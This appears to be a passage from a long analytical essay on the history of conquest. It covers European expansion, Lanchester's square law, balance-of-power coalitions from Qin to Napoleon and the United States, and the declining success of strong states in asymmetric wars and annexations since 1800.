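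India is the main difficulty for Sharman's argument. The East India Company took Bengal in the 1760s and dominated most of the subcontinent by 1818, before steamships, quinine or breech-loading rifles made much difference there. Sharman can reply that the Company relied heavily on Indian soldiers and bankers, but Indian rulers could hire the same soldiers and borrow from the same bankers. The Company did both more reliably, and its navy protected its trade and brought reinforcements, which in practice gave it military advantages that had nothing to do with better muskets.

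Sharman and Hoffman disagree less than they seem to. Sharman is right that drilled European infantry had little to do with the early conquests. But Hoffman counts armed ships and artillery-proof forts as part of gunpowder technology, and Europeans did use those overseas. With a fort and a few ships, a trading company could survive for a century while it waited for a neighbouring state to weaken. In Asia before 1750, local politics decided most outcomes. In Africa after 1870, steam, medicine and rifles let Europeans reach and defeat states that had kept them on the coast for four hundred years, though the Europeans still hired most of their soldiers locally.

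### The expeditions nobody remembers

All of this evidence comes from a biased sample, because people remember Cortés and forget the expeditions that failed. Kokotajlo guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. He doesn't think this weakens his case much, because the Spaniards conquered the two largest empires in the Americas, the Aztec and the Inca.

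His guess leaves out some expeditions that failed because people fought back. In 1517, two years before Cortés sailed, Francisco Hernández de Córdoba landed in Yucatán with about 110 men, and the Maya killed about half of them. Spain did not conquer the last Maya kingdom until 1697. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men inland in Florida in 1528, and only four survived. In 1578 the king of Portugal invaded Morocco with a large army and died there with much of his nobility.

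Our estimate of a small expedition's odds should depend heavily on how many expeditions were attempted. If 40 expeditions each had a 5% chance of conquering a large state, the chance of at least two successes would be about 60%. If we looked only at the successes, we might conclude that a few hundred well-equipped men had good odds, even though 19 out of 20 such expeditions would fail on average. Nobody seems to have made a full list of expeditions with their sizes, targets and results, and without one we can't estimate the true odds.

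AI Impacts describes a small test of whether the conquistadors were just lucky. Kokotajlo knew about Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that someone else had done something similar at around the same time, and then found Albuquerque. This is better than choosing all three cases after the fact, but a search for successful conquerors will find some however many others failed. His stronger argument is that if luck were the whole explanation, the winners should have come from all over the world, but these three came from two neighbouring kingdoms within thirty years.

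A low success rate would matter less to someone worried about takeover than to someone planning one. In most failed expeditions the sponsors lost a few ships, and others soon tried again. If many small actors can each attempt a conquest at little expense, the people they might conquer have to stop every one of them.

### The gap and the level

In some of these cases, the level of technology was nearly the same but the gap between the two sides differed. Adwa and Omdurman were fought within thirty months of each other, and the Mahdists at Omdurman, who had fewer modern rifles than the Ethiopians at Adwa, suffered far heavier losses. The Mapuche held off Spain while they could match its cavalry, but lost to Chile when they couldn't match its rifles. A wide gap evidently helps the attacker, and an opponent who narrows it can sometimes win. But the Manchus conquered China without a general lead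 in weapons, and the East India Company, with about the same lead both times, lost to a united Mughal Empire and later beat a divided one. The defenders' unity seems to have mattered at least as much as the gap, except where the gap was very wide.

The effect of the level of technology is much harder to see, because as it rose, the Europeans' lead over most of the people they attacked grew too. Conquest was faster in Africa in the 1880s than in Mexico's borderlands in the 1580s, and either the higher level of technology or the larger lead could be the reason.

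Wars between near equals are a better test of how the level of technology affects conquest. From 1500 to 1900, Europe's major states fought one another with broadly similar weapons, which advanced from early muskets to machine guns. Several of these states conquered large parts of other continents, but none kept control of the rest of Europe. Hoffman's theory depends on this, since the contest that improved gunpowder weapons also kept any single power from dominating the continent, according to a review in H-France. Rising technology clearly didn't make takeover easy among near equals. It may still have helped would-be conquerors, with alliances cancelling the gain, because they usually faced several enemies at once.

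## Whether rivals unite against a rising conqueror

The usual explanation for why Europe stayed divided for so long is that its states balanced against whichever of them grew too strong. A conqueror's success alarmed the others, and each preferred to fight beside its neighbours early rather than alone later. If every gain adds to the opposition, the last part of the world is the hardest to take. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz summarized this view as "success leads to failure", which Schweller's *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994) quotes as a leading statement of it.

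Whether alarmed states unite against a conqueror is a historical question. But even if they always did, the last part of a conquest wouldn't necessarily be the hardest, because a conqueror who keeps winning may also keep getting stronger.

### What a coalition can stop

Let s be the conqueror's share of the world's military strength, and let q be how many times better each unit of his strength is than everyone else's. On the simplest assumption, he can beat all the others combined if

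q × s > 1 − s.

With 10% of the world's strength he needs a q above 9. With 50%, anything above 1 will do.

The first figure may be far too low. In the 1910s the engineer Frederick Lanchester modeled battles in which every soldier can shoot at any enemy. Suppose the conqueror has x soldiers, his enemies have y, and each of his soldiers disables q times as many enemies per day as one of theirs. The quantity q × x² − y² then stays the same throughout the battle, so he wins if it is above zero at the start. Under this square law, a conqueror with 10% of the world's soldiers needs a q above 81 if the other 90% fight him together. If they are split into nine equal armies and he fights them one after another, a q above 9 is enough, even without reinforcements.

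The figures in this table are illustrative. The second column uses the simple rule.

| Conqueror's share | q needed against one neighbour with 10% | q needed against everyone, simple rule | q needed against everyone, square law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 9 | 81 |
| 20% | 0.5 | 4 | 16 |
| 33% | 0.3 | 2 | 4 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

A united opposition is most dangerous to a conqueror at the beginning, when hardly anyone has a reason to unite. It makes the later stages harder only if it forms late. Suppose he fights his neighbours one at a time until he has a third of the world's strength, and then everyone else unites. Under the simple rule, the q he needs jumps from 0.3 to 2, then falls back to 1 by the time he has half. The middle of the conquest is the hardest part, and the last tenth of the world is the easiest.

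This assumes that he can use everything he takes. Suppose he starts with 20 of the world's 100 units of strength and conquers lands that had another 40, but adds only 10 of those to his own army. He then has 30 units against the remaining 40 and still needs better troops. If the new lands need more soldiers to guard them than they supply, each conquest leaves him weaker, and the last stages really are the hardest. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, call the ability to turn conquests into further strength the cumulativity of power, and expect one state to dominate more easily where cumulativity is high.

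The arithmetic also assumes that the conqueror can bring all his strength to one place. The Greek cities that resisted Persia's invasion in 480 BC stopped it, although Persia had many times their population and, by the table, no Greek alliance could have done so. The Persian army was far from home and relied on a fleet for much of its food, and the Greeks defeated the fleet before they defeated the army.

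### Europe's coalitions on land

The political scientists Jack Levy and William Thompson concluded in *Hegemonic Threats and Great-Power Balancing in Europe, 1495–1999* (2005) that a continental power provoked balancing once it had about one-third of the military resources in the system. In *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (2007), they describe systematic balancing against land powers that came close to hegemony, and none against leading powers that were weaker.

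This is the best quantitative support for the idea that conquerors provoke coalitions, but it comes from Europe, whose history suggested the idea. Only a handful of states came near to dominating Europe in those five centuries, chiefly Habsburg Spain, France under Louis XIV and Napoleon, and Germany twice, so the one-third figure is rough.

Fiammenghi (2011), in *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics*, argues that the effect of a state's growth on its security changes at two thresholds. At first, growth makes the state safer because it attracts allies and deters enemies. Once the state holds more than about a third of the international system's capabilities, its allies begin to fear it more than they fear its enemies, so some leave and neutral states join the other side. Beyond about 45%, opposing it is hopeless, and the other states submit or join it. In principle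 the second threshold should be 50%, but its opponents never cooperate perfectly, so a leading state can be safe with slightly less.

If these figures are right, the dangerous zone is narrow enough that a power with a third of the system's strength could cross it by absorbing one rival with an eighth, provided it did so before the others reacted.

The theory is hard to test, though, because it can explain almost any result. If a coalition formed, one can say the leader was between the thresholds, and if none formed, that the leader was below the first or above the second. A proper test has to measure the shares before checking whether a coalition formed, as Levy and Thompson did for the lower threshold.

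Napoleon's defeat is the standard example of successful balancing, but most European states did not balance against him most of the time. Austria fought France almost alone in 1809. Napoleon invaded Russia in 1812 with more than half a million men, roughly half of them not French, and Russia had little help apart from the war in Spain and Portugal. Many smaller states had joined France out of fear or in the hope of gaining territory. The historian Paul Schroeder uses this record to argue that balancing was never the usual response. Fiammenghi replies that balancing should be judged by the opposition's strength rather than by the number of states, since Denmark and Saxony mattered much less than Britain, Austria and Russia. The opposition eventually became strong enough to defeat Napoleon.

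The timing is a bigger problem for the argument. Prussia and Austria turned on Napoleon in 1813, after he had lost most of his army in Russia. At Leipzig that October, the allies had well over 300,000 men against about 200,000. If fear of his growing power had driven them together, they should have combined by 1807, when he had just beaten Austria, Prussia and Russia in turn. They may have wanted to unite earlier and waited until they could win, but the conqueror the full coalition defeated was already weakened.

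Napoleon was in trouble partly because his conquests had stopped adding to his strength. Spain alone tied down more than 200,000 of his soldiers. His enemies had also been copying his methods, and Prussia rebuilt its army after its defeat in 1806. Waltz calls this internal balancing, since a state strengthens itself instead of looking for allies.

The coalition against Germany and its partners in the 1940s also formed late. In 1939 the Soviet Union signed a pact with Hitler and took eastern Poland as its share. Italy joined Germany in June 1940, when France was nearly beaten, and Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria followed. By the end of that summer, Britain and its empire were fighting almost alone. Germany and Japan then created most of the opposing coalition themselves. Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, Japan attacked the United States in December, and Germany declared war on the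 Americans four days later. It is unclear when, or whether, the Soviet Union and the United States would have combined against Hitler if he had left them alone.

But once the coalition existed, it was too strong for the Axis. The United States sent its allies about $50 billion of supplies, more than a fifth of it to the Soviet Union. Germany and Japan never planned a major campaign together.

Powers at the edge of the European system or outside it did much to defeat the would-be conqueror in both wars. The historian Ludwig Dehio thought Europe had always escaped domination this way, with Russia, and later the United States, coming in to oppose any state that rose in the centre. Levine and Modica give outsiders a similar role, but a fully connected world would have no outside powers to intervene.

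### Why sea powers met less resistance

Britain had the strongest navy for most of the 1700s and 1800s and acquired the largest empire in history, but the other European powers seldom united against it. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, find that over five centuries, states often allied against strong land powers in Europe but much less often against leading sea powers. The more sea power one state had, the fewer and smaller the coalitions against it. Alliances with the leading sea power were also larger and more common than alliances against it.

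Levy and Thompson attribute the difference to what armies and navies can do. A large army can cross a border, occupy a country and remove its government. A navy can blockade ports and seize distant islands, but it poses little threat to a land power like Austria. Sea powers also tend to have small armies and to want trade more than territory in Europe. Other governments might resent paying British prices or losing access to a market, but they feared invasion much more. A rich, distant power could even help them by paying for their wars against a neighbour they feared, as Britain did against Napoleon.

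Fiammenghi objects that the sample includes Portugal and the Netherlands as leading sea powers, although neither came close to dominating a state of its own size. The rest of Europe therefore had little reason to unite against Portugal. If such cases make up much of the sample, they exaggerate how tolerant states are of a dominant navy. States have also sometimes joined forces against stronger sea powers. France and Spain both went to war with Britain during the American War of Independence and helped the thirteen colonies break away.

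Even so, the main finding helps explain how Europeans conquered so much of the world without provoking a general coalition. A conqueror can grow a great deal by taking land from people whom his strongest rivals don't think of as allies, and most of the people who lost land to Europeans were outside the system of states that might have united against a conqueror. The European powers also often had something to gain themselves, and in the 1880s they met in Berlin to agree on rules for claiming African territory.

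Sea powers seem to have escaped coalitions partly because they could not have completed a takeover. Britain's army was too small to conquer Europe. If Britain had built one large enough, it would presumably have alarmed its neighbours as much as France did.

### Eight studies beyond modern Europe

Waltz believed that hegemony had led to balance in every century we know about. Kaufman and colleagues tested this claim where it had received little attention, in a book of eight studies by different scholars. The studies cover systems from the ancient Middle East, Greece, India and China to the Americas and East Asia before 1900. They test whether power stays divided among two or more major states, as Waltz's theory predicts, and whether the process the theory describes keeps it divided. A state counts as balancing only if it is trying to stop a power that could dominate the whole system. Allying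 with that power against a local enemy counts as bandwagoning.

In their cases the outcome was hegemony "over and over again". Some states did try to balance, but other forces overwhelmed them.

In *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, Nexon (2009) reviewed four books on balance-of-power theory and agreed that an even balance is not the natural condition of international politics. In a blog post about the review, *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), he allowed that a weaker theory might survive, but it would have to separate the claim that states sometimes balance against a strong power from the claim that a balance results.

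Eight studies are a small sample, and they overlap, since Rome is central to two of them. Historians also know more about systems that ended in an empire, because empires keep records. The larger problem is that the book's standard for hegemony is lower than takeover. One state has to dominate most of a system, but it only needs to control the other states' foreign policy. Ming China had that kind of influence over Korea, which kept its own king and army. The Ming annexed Vietnam in 1407 but lost it within about twenty years. So the book is better evidence that coalitions often fail than that conquerors often complete a takeover.

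An early coalition succeeded against Assyria, in what is now northern Iraq. In 853 BC about a dozen kings, including those of Damascus and Israel, fought the Assyrian army at Qarqar in Syria. Assyria claimed a victory but made no large gains in the area for several years. The alliance broke up soon after a change of ruler in Damascus. A century later, when Damascus and Israel attacked the small kingdom of Judah, its king sent Assyria silver and gold and asked for help. This was sensible from Judah's point of view, because Damascus and Israel were the more immediate threat. Assyria destroyed Damascus, then Israel, and made Judah a vassal.

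China is the clearest case of rivals failing to unite against a rising conqueror. By the 300s BC seven large states were left, and Qin, in the west, became the most dangerous after its minister Shang Yang reorganised its taxes, laws and army. The other six understood the threat, and their diplomats argued openly for uniting against Qin. They formed several alliances, but none lasted. Hui's *The Triumph of Domination in the Ancient Chinese System* (2007) covers this case. According to Kaufman and colleagues, her wider argument is that ambitious states win by reforming at home and dividing their enemies, sometimes by bribing enemy officials.

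In 284 BC, a coalition that included Qin nearly destroyed the eastern state of Qi, then Qin's main rival. The other members had united against the wrong state. Qi recovered its land but not its former strength. From 230 BC, Qin conquered the remaining six states in nine years. It lost one large army in Chu and reportedly needed 600,000 men to try again. Qi had stayed out of the fighting, and according to the early histories, Qin had bribed Qi's chief minister. Qi was the last state left and the easiest to take, surrendering almost without a battle in 221 BC.

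Rome's enemies had plenty of warning too. In 217 BC, while Rome was fighting Hannibal of Carthage, a Greek politician named Agelaus urged the Greeks to stop fighting one another, because whoever won in Italy would attack them next. Philip V of Macedon allied with Hannibal two years later. Rome responded by allying with Philip's Greek enemies, who kept him busy at home. Around 200 BC several Greek states, including Rhodes and Pergamon, asked Rome to protect them from Philip, who was the nearer threat, although Rome was stronger. Rome defeated Macedon and then the Seleucid kingdom of Syria, with Greek help each time, and by 146 BC it controlled Greece.

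A better alliance might not have saved the Greeks. Fiammenghi thinks that Macedon and later Rome had too many people for the Greek cities to match. Rome lost perhaps 50,000 men in a single day at Cannae in 216 BC and still raised new armies. It also drew soldiers from the Italian peoples it had conquered, so its early victories added to its later strength. France got soldiers from its conquests too, but many of them changed sides in 1813.

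In an earlier book, Hui argues that China and Europe differed because European rulers long relied on loans and hired soldiers, which weakened them over time, while Qin built a state that could draft and tax its own people. Revolutionary France finally did something similar and came closer to dominating Europe than anyone had for centuries. This explanation seems plausible, but Europe also had Britain, protected by the Channel, and Russia, protected by its long distances, and China had no close equivalent of either.

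### Why states fail to combine

Free-riding is the most general obstacle. A coalition that stops a conqueror makes every state safer, including those that did nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten equal states would each gain 100 if he were stopped. Each state that joins the coalition loses 20 and raises the chance of success by ten percentage points. Joining therefore brings a state an expected gain of 10 for a loss of 20, so it stays out. All ten reason the same way and the conqueror wins, although each would have been 80 better off if everyone had joined. With three large states instead of ten, each raises the chance by about 33 points, so each expects to gain about 33 for a loss of 20, and joins.

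Few large states should therefore balance against a conqueror better than many small ones. The long fall in the number of states, which Taagepera measured, may have made coalitions easier to form even without better communications. But having few states does not guarantee successful balancing, since Qin defeated all six of its major rivals.

A conqueror can also break up a coalition by making offers to its members one at a time. In the example, each of the three states gains a net 13 by joining, so a promise worth 14 is enough to keep it out, although its absence leaves each of the others 33 worse off. The promise can be false, as long as the state believes it until the others have lost. Dividing the members is easier when they already hate one another, as many of the peoples of central Mexico did when Cortés arrived.

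Some states join a conqueror to get a share of the gains. The Soviet Union was not weak when it sided with Germany in 1939, and it got half of Poland. Schweller argues that political scientists overlooked this motive because they assumed that states mainly want to protect what they have. They usually thought that a state sides with a dangerous power only when it is too weak to do anything else. This opportunism helps a conqueror most early on, when he has other states' land to offer.

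Uncertainty also makes it harder for rivals to unite. States often don't know which power will become the main threat, and distance makes a stronger power look safer than a weaker one next door. Judah and the Greek states both made that judgement, which saved them from the nearby danger but exposed them to a larger one.

### Do faster messages help the coalition or the conqueror?

The Greeks organised against Persia despite slow news, and other ancient states could warn one another too. The kings at Qarqar assembled an alliance with messengers on foot or on animals, Agelaus knew about a war across the sea, and the Chinese states debated the threat from Qin for a century. Poor communication was a much more serious limit between separate systems of states, as Pizarro's victory in Peru showed.

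There is still good reason to expect faster messages to help coalitions more than conquerors, because allies have to bargain while a conqueror only has to give orders. If a letter takes ten days each way, a conqueror's order reaches his general in ten days, but two governments that need three exchanges of letters to agree on an alliance take sixty. If a message instead takes one day, the order arrives nine days sooner and the alliance is agreed 54 days sooner.

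Faster negotiation helps a coalition only if the victim is still fighting when the allies agree, so the speed of armies matters too. The telegraph favours the coalition when armies still march on dirt roads, because it speeds up negotiations but not the invasion. Trucks and aircraft can return the advantage to the attacker. Germany defeated Poland in about five weeks in 1939 and France in about six in 1940. Britain and France were already allied with Poland when the war began, so slow communication was not what kept them from helping. They had no way of giving Poland much help in five weeks, and they made little attempt to.

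Kaufman and colleagues discuss communications mainly as a help to rulers, who can control more territory when people and messages move faster. They also expect international systems to change quickly when someone invents a better way to govern. Better communications probably help both sides, the conqueror mostly in holding territory and his enemies mostly in agreeing to fight. But faster messages do little to stop rivals from free-riding, taking bribes or hoping for a share of the spoils.

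Better transport did allow larger coalitions to act once their members had decided to. In 1943, American factories could equip armies in Russia and North Africa on a scale no distant ally could have matched in Napoleon's time. This fits the earlier model in which cheaper transport lets a defender's distant allies arrive in time.

### American primacy and the point of no return

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the United States had no equal. Many political scientists expected other powers to combine against it, but those powers formed no military alliance against it. In *World Out of Balance* (2008), Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue that balancing stops once one state is far enough ahead, because rivals can see that even together they would probably lose, and each fears being the first to try. Fiammenghi's upper threshold rests on the same claim, and he places the United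 States beyond it. On his account, the United States passed through the dangerous zone below that threshold almost by accident, because the Soviet Union held it in check for decades and then fell apart, leaving everyone else too far behind.

If this is right, the argument about late stages is wrong where it matters most. Opposition would fade once a conqueror neared half the system's strength, and taking the rest would be easier than the middle stages of his rise.

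The American case is less clear evidence for this than it looks. SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, estimates that the United States accounted for about 37% of the world's military spending in 2024. By that measure, the other states were together strong enough to balance against it if they had all wanted to. But much of the remaining spending was by American allies, and NATO as a whole accounted for about 55% of the world total. Many of the richest states preferred to be on the American side.

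Levy and Thompson can explain the lack of balancing against the United States without assuming that a state can become too powerful to resist. The United States is a distant sea power, and most of its allies are more afraid of a land power nearby. Levy and Thompson also ask why nobody balanced against the United States while it was rising and still weak enough to stop. In the 1940s, when the American economy was larger relative to others than it has been since, Western European governments wanted American troops to stay. Their choice fits the distinction between land and sea powers better than the idea that resistance had become futile.

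Another reply is that states did balance against the United States, but in a milder form. Political scientists such as Robert Pape and T. V. Paul described diplomatic resistance to American policy as "soft balancing". Keir Lieber and Gerard Alexander answered that this was ordinary diplomatic friction under a new name, and Kaufman and colleagues list their objection as a warning against stretching the concept. The warning seems fair, because voting against an ally at the United Nations has very little in common with joining a military coalition like the one that fought Napoleon at Leipzig.

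Christopher Layne predicted in 1993 that new great powers would emerge to balance the United States. He later admitted that he had been wrong, but he still thought his reasoning was correct and that China's rise might gradually prove it. China has since built the world's largest navy by number of ships and now buys much of Russia's oil. But China and Russia have no mutual defense treaty, and China would probably have grown and armed whatever the United States did. If this is balancing, it has taken more than thirty years and has come mostly from one country's economic growth.

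The United States also mostly left the other great powers' territory alone after 1991 and never tried to annex them, so their restraint is weak evidence of how they would have treated a conqueror. Russia and China had nuclear weapons to deter a U.S. attack.

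## Wars, occupations and annexations since 1800

A conqueror can also fail without facing a coalition. Since 1800, strong states have fought many wars against small states and rebel movements that had no help from foreign armies. In the early 1800s the strong side won nearly nine in ten wars between very unequal opponents, but between 1950 and 1999 it won only about half. Very few states have disappeared through conquest since 1945. These trends are the main evidence that conquest became harder again after Europeans had divided up most of the world.

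### When the strong lose

In *How the Weak Win Wars* (2005), the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft compares 200 wars between very unequal opponents. He measures power by multiplying a state's population by the size of its armed forces. He halves the stronger side's figure, because great powers have commitments elsewhere, and includes a war only if the ratio is still at least 5 to 1. In 1965 the United States had 194 million people and 2.5 million in its armed forces, while North Vietnam had 19 million and 256,000. By this measure, the United States was nearly 50 times as powerful, even after the halving.

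| Period | Wars | Won by the stronger side |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 88% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 80% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 65% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 49% |

The decline also appears when he divides the wars into ten-year or five-year periods. It began well before 1945, so nuclear weapons and the United Nations can't fully explain it.

Multiplying population by number of soldiers exaggerates the gaps in power. A state with 3.2 times its opponent's population and 3.2 times its soldiers counts as ten times as powerful, enough to enter the sample. The measure also ignores weapons, so these wars weren't necessarily fought across a wide technology gap. At least in the article that preceded the book, stalemates and unfinished wars count as defeats for the strong side. That is reasonable for judging whether a conqueror can hold a country, but it means the weak side won outright in fewer than half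 of the recent wars.

Arreguín-Toft thinks the outcome depends mainly on whether the two sides use the same kind of strategy. A direct strategy means attacking or blocking the enemy's army. An indirect strategy means attacking the enemy's will to fight, which the weak side does through guerrilla raids and the strong side does through bombing and attacks on civilians. The stronger side should win quickly if both use the same approach, but if their approaches differ, the war drags on and people in the strong state lose patience.

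Arreguín-Toft (2001) tested this on about 170 of the wars. The strong side won 76% of the wars when both sides used the same approach and 37% when their approaches differed. Wars with different approaches also lasted longer, 4.9 years on average compared with 2.7. He attributes the trend to the lessons armies took from the Second World War. The great powers prepared for fast tank battles with one another, while rebels from Algeria to Vietnam copied Mao Zedong's long guerrilla campaign in China.

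His own figures suggest that this explains only a small part of the decline. Wars in which the two sides used different approaches rose from 6% of the total in the early 1800s to 22% after 1950. If the strong side had always won 76% of wars where the approaches matched and 37% of wars where they differed, that shift would have lowered its success rate from about 74% to about 67%. Its success rate actually fell from 88% to 49%, a drop roughly six times as large. The strong side must have become less likely to win even when the approaches matched.

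### Armies that stopped talking to people

In *Rage Against the Machines*, Lyall and Wilson (2009) studied a narrower set of wars, and their explanation has more to do with technology. They collected 286 insurgencies that ended between 1800 and 2005. In each, a non-state group used guerrilla tactics against a government or an occupier, and at least 1,000 people died in battle, with at least 100 casualties on each side. They count a war as a government victory only if the government destroyed the insurgents or ended the war without making political concessions.

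Great powers won 81% of these wars before the First World War and 40% after it. Other states' win rate fell from 80% to 33%. The decline affected both empires fighting overseas and weak governments fighting at home.

Lyall and Wilson blame the way modern armies move and supply themselves. An army in the early 1800s got most of its food and fodder from the people around it, often by force, so it had to learn who lived where, who had grain and who hated whom. This helped it tell rebels from bystanders and recruit local helpers. A mechanised army needs fuel and spare parts that no village can supply. In Iraq, the American army imported even its fast food. A mechanised army also lives on large bases and has fewer foot soldiers to spare, so it learns much less about the population. When soldiers can't tell who the insurgents are, they punish the wrong people, and some of those people join the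 insurgency.

In the simplest test, governments were much less likely to win wars after 1917 than before. This is weak support for the theory, because so much else changed at about the same time. A better test uses only wars after 1917 and measures how mechanised armies were by their number of soldiers per military vehicle. Armies in the most mechanised quarter were about half as likely to win as those in the least mechanised quarter, with other measured differences held constant, but the true reduction in their chances could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 89%.

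Lyall and Wilson also compared two American divisions in northern Iraq in 2003 and 2004. The 101st Airborne, which had fewer vehicles than the 4th Infantry Division, patrolled more on foot and got better information from residents. The benefit didn't last. In November 2004, about nine months after the 101st left Mosul, insurgents attacked the city and most of its police deserted.

The Soviet Union fits the theory poorly. After 1945 it had one of the most mechanised armies in the world, yet by the early 1950s it had used informers, police troops on foot and mass deportations to destroy large guerrilla movements in Ukraine and the Baltic states. So a heavily mechanised state can still get the information it needs, at least if it has a large secret police and few limits on how it treats civilians.

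### Did the wars change, or the odds?

MacDonald (2013), in *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion*, argues that the wars changed much less than the politics around them. Colonial governments in the 1800s had determined leaders at home, few foreign enemies who cared, many local collaborators, and the freedom to choose which rebellions to fight and when. These advantages gave them time to recover from early defeats. By the middle of the 1900s, their successors faced indifferent publics, hostile superpowers and a shrinking supply of collaborators. If MacDonald is right, Britain could not have saved its empire in the 1950s by returning to armies that fought on foot.

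The end of the European empires mostly supports him. The Second World War left Britain, France and the Netherlands short of money, and Japan's victories in 1941 and 1942 had shown their Asian subjects that the colonial powers could be beaten. The United States helped push the Dutch out of Indonesia in 1949 by threatening to cut off aid. France had broken most of the rebel forces inside Algeria by 1960 but still left in 1962. Britain defeated insurgents in Malaya and Kenya but still gave both countries independence. The promise of independence helped it win in Malaya.

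Those cases also show that win rates are a poor measure of success in holding territory. Malaya and Kenya can count as British victories, although Britain lost both colonies. Many other colonies became independent without a war large enough to enter these samples. The decline in holding territory was therefore larger than it appears in the war data. Most of it happened in about thirty years, too fast for any gradual change in weapons to explain by itself.

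A separate problem is that the mix of wars changed. Many wars in the 1800s were colonial conquests of people who had no state, few guns and no foreign allies. By 1950 few such people were left to conquer, and a larger share of wars took place inside new, poor states that could barely govern their capitals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that strong states win 90% of colonial conquests and 40% of civil wars throughout the period. If colonial conquests fall from four-fifths of the sample to one-fifth, the overall success rate falls from 80% to 50%, though neither kind of war has become harder to win.

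The decline also appears within a single kind of war. Enterline and Magagnoli, in *Counterinsurgency Wars do succeed*, studied 66 cases in which a foreign power fought insurgents. The foreign power achieved military success in 24 of the cases before 1946 (about 72%) and 16 of those afterwards (48%). This decline is smaller than the fall from 81% to 40% that Lyall and Wilson found for great powers, though the comparison is rough because the two studies use different dates and definitions. The sample is also small enough that four more successes in the later wars would have halved the gap.

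Wars missing from the data probably don't explain the decline. Lyall and Wilson admit they undercounted insurgencies before 1900, especially those in which a government wiped out the rebels and their society. Including these would raise the early success rate and make the decline steeper.

On this evidence, holding a hostile population probably became harder, with the chance of victory falling by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points. It is much less clear that technology was the main reason.

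### States stopped disappearing

Wars changed borders less often after 1945. In a 2001 article, the political scientist Mark Zacher described a "territorial integrity norm", the rule that states should not use force to change the borders between them. He found that about 80% of wars over territory before 1945 ended with some land changing hands, compared with about 30% after. He found no successful case of major territorial expansion after 1976.

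Tanisha Fazal, who also studies international politics, counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. By her count, a state died about every three years between 1816 and 1945, when there were far fewer states than today. Many of these states lay between rival powers. *Putin is breaking 70 years of norms by invading Ukraine* gives Poland, Korea in 1905 and Estonia in 1940 as examples. Violent state death has almost ceased since 1945. The clearest exception is North Vietnam's conquest of South Vietnam in 1975. Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, but a US-led coalition drove it out within seven months.

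In *The Return of Conquest?* (2022), Fazal attributes the change to a norm against conquest, which the United States promoted from Woodrow Wilson's presidency onwards. She adds that Wilson found the norm easy to support because the United States had already finished taking land from Native Americans and others as it expanded west. He was also unmoved when Egyptians and Indians asked for his support. A norm against conquest suits a state that already has the territory it wants, and may not survive if that state's aims change.

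*The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Altman 2020) disputes much of this, using a more complete list of attempts to take territory. Attempts to conquer whole states did become rare, but attempts to take parts of states remained far more common than earlier studies had recognised. The method changed most. Before 1945, an attacker often started a war and then tried to occupy a large area. Attackers now more commonly seize a small area quickly and hope the owner won't go to war over it. They increasingly choose places with few inhabitants and no garrison, as China did in the 1990s when it occupied Mischief Reef, which the Philippines also claims. Altman's book *Taking Territory* (2026) makes a similar argument, according to the Dickey Center at Dartmouth.

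Altman's results are hard to reconcile with a strong norm against taking territory. Seizures of small, empty, undefended places have not declined, though such a norm should have discouraged them too. He concludes that states are trying to avoid war, and that conquest changed because war declined. Zacher's figures could easily miss these small seizures, because a study that starts from wars leaves out land that nobody fought over. Fazal could reply that the norm is much stronger against destroying a state than against taking a reef, which would fit both sets of data.

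Small seizures are unlikely to add up to a takeover. Crimea, which Russia took from Ukraine in 2014, has an area of about 27,000 km². A state that took that much land every year would need almost 5,000 years to get all the land outside Antarctica. The seizures also don't look like steps in a plan of expansion. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, find that the economic or ethnic value of the land mostly does not explain the seizures. They suggest that officers often seize territory because it helps their careers.

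A change in borders is also a poor measure of control. Fazal counts the American invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq as violent state deaths because the United States removed both governments, though it left the borders alone. The Soviet Union controlled Poland's foreign policy for more than forty years without annexing the country. Conquest has therefore declined less than the near-disappearance of annexation suggests. But the United States did not keep control of Afghanistan or Iraq. The Afghan government it had supported for almost twenty years fell in August 2021, before the last American troops had left.

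### Ukraine

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was an old-fashioned attempt to conquer an entire state. Russia had more than three times Ukraine's population and attacked with between 150,000 and 200,000 troops, but it failed to take Kyiv. The share of Ukraine under Russian control, including the land Russia had held since 2014, peaked at about a quarter in March 2022 and was about a fifth at the end of 2025.

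Russia's first invasion force was far too small to hold Ukraine even if Kyiv had fallen. James Quinlivan, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, popularised a rule of thumb that controlling a hostile population can take 20 soldiers for every 1,000 inhabitants, or 800,000 for a country of about 40 million. By this crude rule, Russia had at most a quarter of the soldiers it needed.

The fighting in Ukraine fits Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of invasion well. In 2022 both armies had few troops for the length of the front, and both broke through, Russia in February and Ukraine near Kharkiv in September. Then each side mobilised hundreds of thousands more people, laid mines and dug in. Ukraine's 2023 offensive failed despite Western tanks. Russia gained less than 1% of Ukraine's area in each of 2024 and 2025. Cheap drones made the line even harder to cross, because either side could see and hit almost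 anything that moved within several kilometres of the front.

However, Ukraine's supporters gave it well over $100 billion in military aid, though they sent no armies, so we can't tell how long a dense front would have held without their help. The Iran–Iraq war of 1980 to 1988 is closer to a fair test, since the two sides were roughly equal and no foreign army came to save either one. It ended near the old border after several hundred thousand deaths. But Israel took Sinai, the West Bank and the Golan Heights from three neighbours in six days in 1967, and still holds most of what it took outside Sinai. Attacks between states with similar technology can still succeed, but modern weapons seem to make them very slow when both armies are large enough to cover the front and neither controls the air.

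The war may yet matter more through its effect on what other states attempt. In an essay excerpted by RealClearWorld as *Conquest Is Back* (2025), Fazal warns that more states may be tempted to fight wars of conquest if Russia keeps parts of Ukraine, especially if other governments recognise the transfer. Some leaders already speak less carefully about conquest. In January 2025 Donald Trump, then US president-elect, refused to rule out using force to take Greenland or the Panama Canal.

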